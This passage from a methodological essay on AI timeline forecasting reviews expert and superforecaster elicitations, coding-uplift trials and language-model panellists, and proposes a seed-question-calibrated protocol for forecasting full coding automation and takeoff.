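Some tournament questions matched inputs to existing timeline models, so Hadshar could replace the modellers' judgements with the forecasters'. In the biological anchors model, Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to match a person, but changed some of the inputs that determine when developers could afford it.

| Source of the inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
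|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters' medians for some inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |

The median date for transformative AI moved to about 2080. Cotra's had been 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022.

In a companion post, Hadshar did the same with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the required computation from how AI performance improves with scale. The median was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' forecasts and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The growth rate of spending on training made the largest difference. Epoch AI used 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%. Spending of $35 million in 2024 that grows 11% a year reaches about $530 million by 2050, whereas $60 million in 2023 growing 34% a year passes that amount by 2031.

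With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked superforecasters for that probability directly, their median was 3.75%. The definitions differed somewhat, and forecasters can supply an input without accepting the rest of the model. They may have expected obstacles that the model leaves out, or they may never have worked out what their views on spending and software implied. Asking for the final probability instead of the inputs changed the result by a factor of 14, far more than performance weighting changed any result in the ice-sheet studies.

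### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In its next project, the institute asks shorter questions more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey, begun in June 2025, of 339 experts from universities, AI companies, economics and policy. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and explain their reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, whereas the glaciologists in 2018 spent six to eight hours on their private answers.

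The three percentiles divide the possible values into four equally likely bands, so the answers could be scored for accuracy in the same way as the glaciologists' answers, with 25% of the true values expected in each band. The score would barely test judgments about extremes, because nobody gives a 5th or 95th percentile. The institute would also need enough questions with known answers.

In the first three surveys, about half the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement among the experts. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected less on most questions. For example, the median expert thought AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student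 several days each. The median member of the public said 50%.

One question put to the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had a problem that would be familiar to the organisers of the ice-sheet elicitations. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panellists to predict how the panel would describe the world in 2030. The original report treated the answers as the probability of each scenario, giving "rapid" 23%. This was an error, because someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* credits titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* forecast, with a full explanation of the error and thanks the institute for revising its report.

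The question about Millennium Prize Problems had strict terms. AI counts as having substantially helped if five specialists would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. A problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem already solved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives median probabilities for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%. Linear interpolation between these two expert medians gives 50% in about 2037, roughly 17 years before the date in the 2024 survey, although the survey did not count AI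 assistance or require official acceptance.

Under these rules, a solution from September 2026 cannot count before late 2028. The superforecaster in the interview, Dan Mayland, had noticed the two-year wait and gave only 2% for 2027. He will score very well on that question, but the score will not distinguish him from someone who gave 2% because they thought AI could not do the mathematics. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from a solution.

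### Who was wrong, and by how much

In October 2026, Todd compared the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. The table adds the median expert's figure for FrontierMath from Murphy and colleagues.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
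| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts' misses all underestimated AI progress. On FrontierMath, AI passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 about four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He estimates that what the company heads promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected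 no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

This is one panellist's informal scoring, on questions he chose, and he gives no calibration scores. The five misses are also not fully independent, because all five quantities depend on how fast AI improves, and a single mistaken belief about that could have produced them all. That shared dependence less easily explains the size of the errors.

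The panel's error on work is less clear. The panellists were given a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panellist who started from 2% and forecast 4% for the end of 2025 was predicting that use would double. Measured from the later midpoint, use rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. So the panel may have overestimated the growth and still forecast too low a level because its starting figure was too low.

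Todd attributes his own errors to two habits. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as small, although that doubling may take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He thinks he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey of another group, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% on the same mathematics test, FrontierMath. The result was 40.7%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, had expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The survey's forecasts were less accurate for simple computer tasks, where the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, and for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the forecast was 20 percentage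 points too low. Good short-range forecasts of AI were therefore possible, although choosing prominent experts and proven forecasters for the panel did not produce them on FrontierMath.

Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a large forecasting tournament, but its questions were about world politics. Their accuracy didn't carry over to AI, where their forecasts were at least as far off as the experts'. This matters for structured expert judgement in particular, because their tournament record resembles a high score on seed questions from the wrong field.

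### Developers' estimates of their own speedup

The AI Futures forecasts rely on coding uplift, for which much of the evidence comes from self-reports. METR tested such reports in early 2025 with a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower.

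The programmers in the trial believed they had an uplift of 1.25, meaning they worked at 1.25 times their normal speed, but the measured uplift was 0.84. The AI Futures formula gives a date for full coding automation with an uplift of 1.25 but not with 0.84, because there is no extra speed to double. The trial is too old and too small to show how much AI helps programmers now, but it is still useful because it shows that they were wrong even about the direction of an effect on work they had just finished.

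METR's 2026 follow-up, the source of the estimate of 1.04 to 1.2, lost many developers who refused to work without AI. Suppose that AI gives half of all developers an uplift of 1.2 and the other half an uplift of 2. The true average is 1.6, but if half of the second group stays away, the average among participants is 1.47. As AI becomes more useful, more people have reason to stay away, so this bias probably grows over time. The self-reports were too high in 2025 and the 2026 trial was probably too low, so estimating the true uplift requires judgement within the wide range between them.

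### Nine cybersecurity experts

Researchers modeling harm from AI misuse have come closer to the protocols used for ice sheets. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran the IDEA protocol on one scenario, in which a criminal group breaks into a small company and demands a ransom. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part.

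The model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. For each factor, the experts imagined AI systems at five levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task the system could complete on a standard test, so each expert made up to 50 estimates. Each estimate included a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. A full set came to 200 numbers, which the experts could revise after an online discussion. To save time, the organisers left out factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI. Murray and colleagues still estimated that a single model took up to a month of part-time work.

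Some answers contained clear mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same estimates for all five levels of ability on one factor. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, possibly in part because a probability cannot exceed 1.

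The organisers had no true values to check the answers against, so they tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. They took a low correlation as a possible sign of misjudged confidence. That is reasonable if all the experts have the same information, but an expert who knows something the others don't should be both far from the average and confident, and would do badly on this measure. As the organisers acknowledge, the whole group could also be far from the truth.

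Murray and colleagues describe a separate check in which they secretly changed three of the twelve baseline probabilities, and the accompanying explanations, before sending the set to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three. This is a good test of whether a reviewer is paying attention, and other panels could easily copy it. It doesn't measure calibration, because it involved only one reviewer and planted errors.

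The nine experts did some calibration exercises, but only as practice. The organisers left out the IDEA protocol's seed questions, which would have shown whose 200 estimates to trust, and gave every expert the same weight.

### Language models as panellists

Most experts won't spend a month on each of nine models, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five imaginary cybersecurity specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and in some cases the humans' estimate of total harm was more than ten times as large. The language model also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which contradicted its instruction to assume that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

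In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models against known answers. They took published success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other results. When they concealed the names of the agents and the tests, the estimates became little better than noise, so the panels were using knowledge of particular AI systems and not just patterns in the numbers.

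These hidden results work like seed questions. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals. For comparison, the 90% ranges of Carla, the overconfident expert in the earlier worked example, contained 6 of 16 true values (38%), and she received almost no weight.

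The five simulated experts were also less varied than five people would be. Different characters played by one model gave answers 2.4 points apart, while one character played by different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After a round of feedback, the gap between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Agreement among characters played by one model is therefore poor evidence that they are right. A panel drawn from several models would show more of the uncertainty.

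Lorenz and Fritz also reran the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation with simulated glaciologists. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave medians of about 6.5 centimetres, roughly half the human panel's 12. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The original study may have been in the models' training data, so even partial agreement with the human panel proves little. But a simulated panel is easy to rerun with new evidence. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28% after the researchers added ice measurements published since 2018 to the briefing, though nobody has repeated this test with the original 22 glaciologists.

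Language models, like people, can misread a question. In a rerun of the ransom study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of the payment, but four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error in the simulated experts' written reasoning, reworded the question and asked it again.

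ForecastBench is a continuing contest on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI entries are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best human forecasters. The institute planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026. These would test whether AI systems can state a sound range, the task on which Lorenz and Fritz's panels did worst.

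### Calibration without weights

A workshop of 22 specialists concluded that calibration against known outcomes remains unresolved for simulated experts, and that human panels offer no firm standard either, because they disagree with each other (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). In one study cited by Lorenz and Fritz, two human panels estimated how much AI would help criminals write malicious software. The panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, but GPT-5.1's were within 5 points of one panel's.

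Two further difficulties came up at the workshop. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and it is unclear whether superforecasters can take their place on such technical questions. Using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is also circular, because a system that is wrong about what AI can do may be wrong about its own risks in the same way. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model against controlled trials, for instance by comparing its estimates with how much AI helps novices complete a hacking challenge.

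None of the AI exercises described here weighted its experts by their scores on seed questions. Lorenz and Fritz came closest, because they had known answers and used Cooke's classical model for the ice-sheet rerun, but they chose its equal-weight version. The Forecasting Research Institute compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more AI progress. If the same were true of experts, weighting them by past accuracy would have done little to correct their forecasts, almost all of which underestimated the pace of progress.

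## How to run a calibrated elicitation for AI timelines and takeoff

The proposed protocol would weight AI experts by their scores on seed questions. The private answers and scoring come from the ice-sheet panels, the conditional questions from studies of AI forecasters, and the frequent repetition from forecasting panels. Each part has been used before, but nobody has tested the combination.

About 18 experts answer the target and seed questions privately in the same week. Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, so the organisers publish an equally weighted result straight away. The seed questions resolve over the next four months. The organisers then score the experts on them, publish a performance-weighted result and start another round.

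### Targets with a definite meaning

Four hard-to-measure quantities strongly affect the forecasts. An organiser could ask about them as follows, naming the same AI company in each question.

| Quantity | Question | Use in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift now | If the company's engineers had worked without AI last quarter, how many times smaller would the value of their output have been? | Starting point for the forecast |
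| Growth of uplift | If that number is 2 today, what will it be in twelve months? | Gives the doubling time |
| AI's part in the acceleration | Without AI's help, how fast would the company's models have improved over the past six months, as a multiple of their earlier pace? | Divide the actual pace by the answer |
| Scarcity of computing power | If the company had ten times as much research labour but no more computing power for experiments, how many times faster would its software improve? | Shows how far computing power limits automated research |

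The question about present uplift is framed in terms of value because AI changes what engineers choose to build. Epoch AI notes, of its estimates for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, that engineers would build less or build differently without AI. Present uplift has to be a target question rather than a seed question because, as METR (2026) concluded in February, even randomised trials can no longer measure it reliably.

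Few people have an intuition for the doubling time of "uplift minus 1", but an engineer can imagine how productive her team will be in a year. If uplift is 2 today and she expects 6.3 in twelve months, uplift minus 1 grows from 1 to 5.3, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 5 months.

The third question asks for the pace of progress without AI rather than the percentage of the acceleration due to AI, because the percentage is ambiguous. Suppose progress runs at 3 times its old pace and an expert attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the expert means 80% of the added pace, progress without AI would run at 1.4 times the old pace, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 3/1.4, or about 2.1. If the expert means 80% on a multiplicative scale, the factor is 3 to the power of 0.8, or about 2.4.

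The answer about computing power gives the exponent that Cotra set at 0.5 when she estimated how much AI was speeding up researchers. An expert who answers 3.2 agrees with her, because 10 to the power of 0.5 is about 3.2. An answer of 2.5 corresponds to an exponent of 0.4.

Participants can interpret terms differently even when those terms are carefully defined. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The organisers defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They also specified that a team applying old methods to more computing power would have about three months to adapt them. The participants' written reasons still suggested that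 some had understood the terms differently.

Organisers can check whether experts mean different things by the same terms before anyone gives a number. One technique, which anthropologists call pile sorting, is to have each expert group cards labelled with terms such as "coding", "research" and "experiment", and explain the groups. Two experts who put "choosing which experiment to run" in different piles probably mean different things by "coding uplift".

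The organisers should also ask experts directly for the date of full coding automation, because the dates implied by superforecasters' inputs have differed sharply from their direct forecasts before. They can then show each expert her direct forecast next to the date her other answers imply, and let her revise either.

### Probabilities for rival structures

A better estimate of today's doubling time doesn't show whether that time will change. The organisers therefore need a probability for each plausible model structure, and then percentiles for the parameters under each. The table starts from an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, and counts an uplift of 20 as full coding automation, as Kokotajlo did.

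| Structure | Uplift after 12 months | Wait for full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time stays constant | 6.3 | 21 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 7.1 | 18 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 5.8 | 25 months |
| Constant doubling time, but growth stops at an uplift of 10 | 6.3 | No date |

A year of data would barely distinguish these structures, because present estimates of uplift already range from about 1 to 4. The last row matters most. In the August forecast by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead gives one reason to take it seriously: AI's reliability and judgement may improve more slowly than its technical skill, and eventually slow the growth of uplift.

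The main structural question about takeoff is whether each doubling of AI's ability would take less time than the last once AI does all the research, if the supply of chips stayed fixed. The organisers should ask experts for the probabilities of "less", "about the same" and "more". Every list of structures also needs a "none of these" option, so that an expert can report, for example, a 30% chance that the model is wrong in a way nobody has written down.

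Data can settle some disputes about structure. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, contrasts an older trend that doubled every 7 months with a recent one that doubles every 3.5. Over a year, task length would grow 3.3 times on the slower trend and 10.8 times on the faster one, so twelve months of results should show which is continuing. The organisers can also show the panel a test like Epoch AI's, which fitted several candidate curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

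Conditional questions help find the evidence that would change people's minds. In METR's pilot, the specialists' median probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the question assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Seeing AI do this would therefore remove most of the disagreement. Success on day-long research tasks would not, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The two groups still disagreed widely about whether a threefold acceleration would lead to extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year.

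The organisers should publish a forecast for each structure as well as the combined one, since a planner may distrust the probabilities used to combine them. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* describes how analysts handled this problem for the Port of Los Angeles. They first worked out the conditions in which strengthening a terminal against flooding would pay, and how probable those conditions would have to be to justify the cost. They turned to the uncertain sea-level estimates only then. A regulator could do the same with a rule that is worthwhile only if AI research accelerates sharply.

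One objection is that glaciologists can check their answers against the amount of ice and the geological record, but nobody has comparable limits for how much better AI software could become. This matters for the structures and the upper tails.

AI research has limits on speed, even if nobody knows how capable AI can eventually become. Factories can make only so many chips a year, and experiments and training runs take time. When Lifland and colleagues changed their model in August so that developers had to retrain an AI before benefiting from better software, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecasts. The organisers should ask each expert which limit would bind first before asking for a 5th or 95th percentile. However, the known limits may be too distant to narrow a short-range forecast. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration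 at Anthropic over the next year. The physical limits on ice were also less firm than they looked, since the first ice-cliff model exceeded one of them.

### Recruiting the panel

The panel needs six people from each of three groups: staff at AI companies, outside researchers and experienced forecasters. Staff see unreleased models and internal data. Outside researchers know the measurement problems and have less at stake. Forecasters have practice stating probabilities, though their record on AI is poor. The choice of people matters because opinions differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in one 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

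Many of the best-informed people own shares in AI companies, which could bias their answers in either direction. An employee might exaggerate progress to attract investors, or play it down to avoid regulation. Hanea and Nane recommend a consent form on which experts disclose conflicts of interest. For this panel, the form should cover employment, shares, bets on AI milestones and public campaigning for or against a slowdown.

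Scoring doesn't solve this problem, because an employee could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a large weight and then shade her answers to the target questions. The organisers should recalculate the result without each company's staff in turn and publish the differences. They should also stay independent of the companies. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought no organisation should provide services to an AI developer and later audit it, and the same rule makes sense here.

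Employees of AI companies may know important facts that they cannot share with the panel, but they can often state a percentile without revealing the evidence behind it. The organisers could copy the terms of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which allowed the company to remove non-public information but kept METR's right to disclose that information had been removed and whether any finding depended heavily on it. The organisers should also publish the employees' pooled distribution separately from everyone else's. If the employees expect much faster progress, readers will know that private evidence or a shared bias explains the difference, but not which.

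### Seeds that resolve within months

Hanea and Nane advise using at least 15 seeds, which suggests aiming for 16. Some questions will turn out to be ambiguous or won't resolve in time, and at least ten must remain for the scoring to be worthwhile. Seeds about the future also save money. For seeds about the past, Hanea and Nane say a facilitator must sit with the experts, in person or by video, because they might look up the answers. Nobody can look up next quarter's results, so busy researchers can answer those seeds alone.

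Here are four possible seeds for a panel that meets in December 2026.

| Seed question | Source of the answer | Related target |
|---|---|---|
| In the first quarter of 2027, what percentage of contributor-days on the public Codex repository will represent more than 24 hours of work without AI? | A repeat of Epoch AI's analysis | Growth of uplift |
| By what factor will the longest 80% time horizon that METR has published by the end of March exceed the longest one published today? | METR's published results | Pace of progress |
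| AI agents have a week to improve a small language model. How many times larger will the improvement be with ten times the computing power? | An experiment that the organisers commission | Scarcity of computing power |
| Of the changes that AI agents write for 50 named open-source projects in January, what percentage will the maintainers undo within 60 days? | Public project records | Value of AI-written code |

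In the analysis behind the Codex question, Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated work exceeded 24 hours on 2% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, but they can still be used for a seed question, which only requires a repeatable measurement. The organisers would have to decide in advance which models to use, since newer ones might give different estimates for the same code.

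The organisers should leave seeds about a company out of its own employees' scores, because they may already know the answers. Someone at OpenAI may know how its engineers' output is changing, for example, and someone at any AI company may know when a new model will come out. The organisers should also put the seeds and targets in random order, which Hanea and Nane suggest because experts concentrate less well towards the end of a long questionnaire.

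Sixteen seed questions about AI may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The chi-square score assumes independent errors, but most measures of AI progress depend on one underlying trend. For example, *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If an expert's errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

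*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent errors. With 16 seeds and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 2.9. With 0.45 it is 2.1, and with 0.1 it is 6.4.

The organisers can lower the correlation by writing seeds that depend less on the overall pace. The questions about computing power and undone changes already do this, and a question about which of two tests will show the larger gain would too. But such seeds reveal less about how well experts judge the overall pace, which is what the forecast most needs to get right. It would be better to collect seeds over several rounds. Eight rounds over two years or more would include several different surprises about the pace, although experts who misjudge it once will often do so again. Until then, the organisers should also calculate the weights as if there were only three seeds, and see whether the result changes.

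**Skill at forecasting the next four months may not carry over to a period when AI does most of the research.** *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly notes that expert surveys are difficult to calibrate because nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence.

Seed questions can still identify experts who should not be trusted. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only half the true values over four months is unlikely to do better over four years. Good performance on the seeds is much weaker evidence that an expert can be trusted over the longer period. The organisers should therefore use performance weights only for quantities close to the seeds, such as the growth of uplift over the next year. They should use equal weights for the probabilities of rival theories, also because seeds answered in percentiles don't test how well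 someone assigns such probabilities.

### Dependence between inputs

Errors in different inputs can also be correlated. AI gave programmers little help until recently, so if the uplift it gives them is already high, that uplift has probably been growing fast. A high present uplift and a short doubling time both make the forecast date earlier, so treating them as independent makes the range of dates too narrow.

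Suppose an expert thinks present uplift is equally likely to be 1.4 or 3, and the doubling time equally likely to be 3.5 or 7 months. If uplift is 20 at full automation, the four combinations give these waits.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Wait | Probability if independent | Probability if high uplift usually goes with fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 months | 11 months | 25% | 40% |
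| 1.4 | 3.5 months | 19 months | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 7 months | 23 months | 25% | 10% |
| 1.4 | 7 months | 39 months | 25% | 40% |

The last column shows the results if high uplift and fast growth go together four times out of five. The chance of waiting more than three years rises from 25% to 40%, although the expert's view of each input has not changed.

The organisers can elicit how the inputs are related as the 2018 ice-sheet panel did, by asking each expert, "If present uplift turned out to be above your median, what is the chance that the doubling time is below your median?" They should then repeat the question for the extremes. Experts need to answer separately for each structure, because a bottleneck that stops the growth of uplift could also change how the inputs are related.

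The number of parameter pairs limits how large the model can be. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45, and that most AI risk models assume the parameters are independent. The 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model would have 528 pairs. A panel can manage perhaps five inputs, plus questions about the four or five pairs that affect the date most.

There is a little evidence about how some pairs of quantities are related. After a game in which three people acted out research with much more capable AI, METR (2026) tentatively considered what would follow if AI with 17 times the time horizon of February's models made people 3 times as fast. Speed would then grow as the time horizon to the power of 0.39, so each doubling of the horizon would make people about 1.3 times as fast. An expert who expects the horizon to double five times in a year but people's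 speed to barely change should have a reason for rejecting this relationship.

### An invented panel of three

Dana works at an AI company, Emil is an outside researcher and Farah is a forecaster. The organisers ask them what uplift will be in a year if it is 2 today. Their medians are 11.8, 6.3 and 3.8, which imply that uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5, 5 and 8 months. If full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20, it would arrive in about 15, 21 and 34 months. Each expert also gives a 5th and a 95th percentile, and answers 16 seed questions.

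| Expert | Doubling time, 5th / 50th / 95th percentile (months) | Wait, 5th / 50th / 95th percentile (months) | True seed values in each band | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2.5 / 3.5 / 5 | 11 / 15 / 21 | 3, 4, 5, 4 | 0.006 | 1.6 | 0% |
| Emil | 3 / 5 / 11 | 13 / 21 / 47 | 1, 6, 7, 2 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Farah | 4.5 / 8 / 14 | 19 / 34 / 59 | 1, 4, 8, 3 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 21% |

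Seven true values fell outside Dana's 90% ranges, when she should expect one or two. Her calibration score is below the 0.05 cutoff that the organisers announced beforehand. The organisers average the experts' probability densities as in the classical model.

| Weights | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11 months | 21 months | 56 months | 37% |
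| Performance | 13 months | 25 months | 55 months | 27% |
| Performance, with 16 seeds counted as 3 | 11 months | 21 months | 56 months | 37% |

Performance weighting makes the median later by more than four months, because Dana, who was the most optimistic about speed, gets no weight. She lost it because her ranges on the seed questions were too narrow, with true values falling both above and below them, which doesn't show that her median is wrong. The classical model can't widen her range while keeping her median.

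The last row shows what happens if the seeds mostly share one trend. The software for the classical model lets an analyst keep the observed shares but score them as if there were fewer seeds. Hanea and Nane advise doing this only to compare panels with different numbers of seeds, but it also works as a check here. With three effective seeds, the accuracy scores become 0.51, 0.96 and 0.80. Everyone passes, and the weights are 34%, 32% and 34%. Dana's narrow ranges now earn her slightly more weight than Emil gets, even though the same answers excluded her before. The weights are almost equal only by coincidence, but with so few effective seeds, the scores can no longer separate a good expert from a poor one. The organisers should then lead with the equally weighted result.

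These figures all assume the doubling time stays constant. Suppose the three experts, with equal weights, give a 20% chance that growth in uplift stalls before full automation and stays stalled for years. The chance of automation within 18 months then falls from 37% to 29% with equal weights and from 27% to 21% with performance weights, and the medians become 28 and 31 months. The possibility of a stall moves the equally weighted median by seven months, more than the choice of weights does, and none of the seeds tests it.

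The organisers should also recompute the result with each expert removed in turn. Without Emil, the performance-weighted median becomes 34 months, and without Farah it becomes 21. They should do this even for experts with no weight, because every expert's answers help to set the background range. When Hanea and Nane removed one such expert from the 2012 ice-sheet panel, the pooled accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

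### Publishing and repeating

The organisers should publish every question and every expert's percentiles, scores and reasons, under code names if the experts prefer, so that readers can apply their own weights. They should publish the scoring rules before anyone answers, because a forecaster who chooses a method after seeing the results cannot easily show that the results didn't influence the choice. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress had run at 58–66% of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, but when they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures and explained why.

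**The answers may be out of date within months.** According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and by August it had moved earlier again. A careful elicitation often takes a year to prepare, so it could be obsolete before anyone reads it.

Repeating the exercise every four months helps, especially if later rounds cover only a handful of targets and take two or three hours. The organisers can also prepare for surprises by asking the experts for conditional forecasts, for example a second set of percentiles that would apply if the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises twice as fast as expected. If it does, they can publish the new forecast the next day without reconvening the experts. They can hold an extra round for surprises that nobody prepared for. Participants in Jackson and colleagues'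 workshop generally agreed that a fixed calendar is not enough and that new evidence, such as the release of a much stronger model, should prompt an update.

**A published forecast may change what happens.** Companies that read a forecast of takeoff in 2027 may invest more and make it happen sooner, while governments may respond with rules that delay it. Forecasters can also want a particular response. In November, Lifland and colleagues used their new forecast to argue for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development.

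The usual remedy is to forecast under stated conditions, as the AI Futures Project now does by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. The organisers can then ask separately how likely a slowdown is. The main forecast's meaning stays clear, but nobody can score it if governments impose a slowdown. This is much less of a problem for the four-month seed questions, since few companies or governments can change course so quickly. Asking experts for a forecast under each of two policies would also show whether they think a slowdown would matter.

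### Signs of a failed exercise

The organisers should decide in advance what would count as failure, because after months of work they will be tempted to explain away a bad result. They should not publish a performance-weighted forecast if fewer than two experts score above 0.05, or if performance weights do worse than equal weights on held-out seeds for two or three rounds in a row. A single round is weak evidence because AI seeds are so closely related.

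If most of the panel errs in the same direction on most of the seed questions, the whole field probably shares a mistaken belief about the pace of progress. Reweighting the experts cannot correct this. The organisers should publish the direction and size of the errors next to the forecast and recruit people who disagreed with the majority. They should not shift everyone's answers by the average error, because the next error may be in the other direction.

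Other failures show up before any seed resolves. An expert's direct date for full coding automation may be more than twice as far away as the date her inputs imply, even after she has seen both. If that happens with a third of the panel, the experts do not believe the model, and the organisers should publish the direct dates and redesign the model. A large share of probability on "none of these" also means that the experts do not believe the model. If the written reasons show that people answered different questions, the organisers should discard the target and reword it for the next round.

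The exercise has also failed if the forecast depends on one person or one company. In the invented panel, removing Emil moves the performance-weighted median by about nine months, which is unavoidable with three experts but would be alarming with 18. If AI companies stop their staff from taking part, or cut so much from their staff's reasons that the rest no longer explains the numbers, the organisers should present the result as the forecast of a panel of outsiders.
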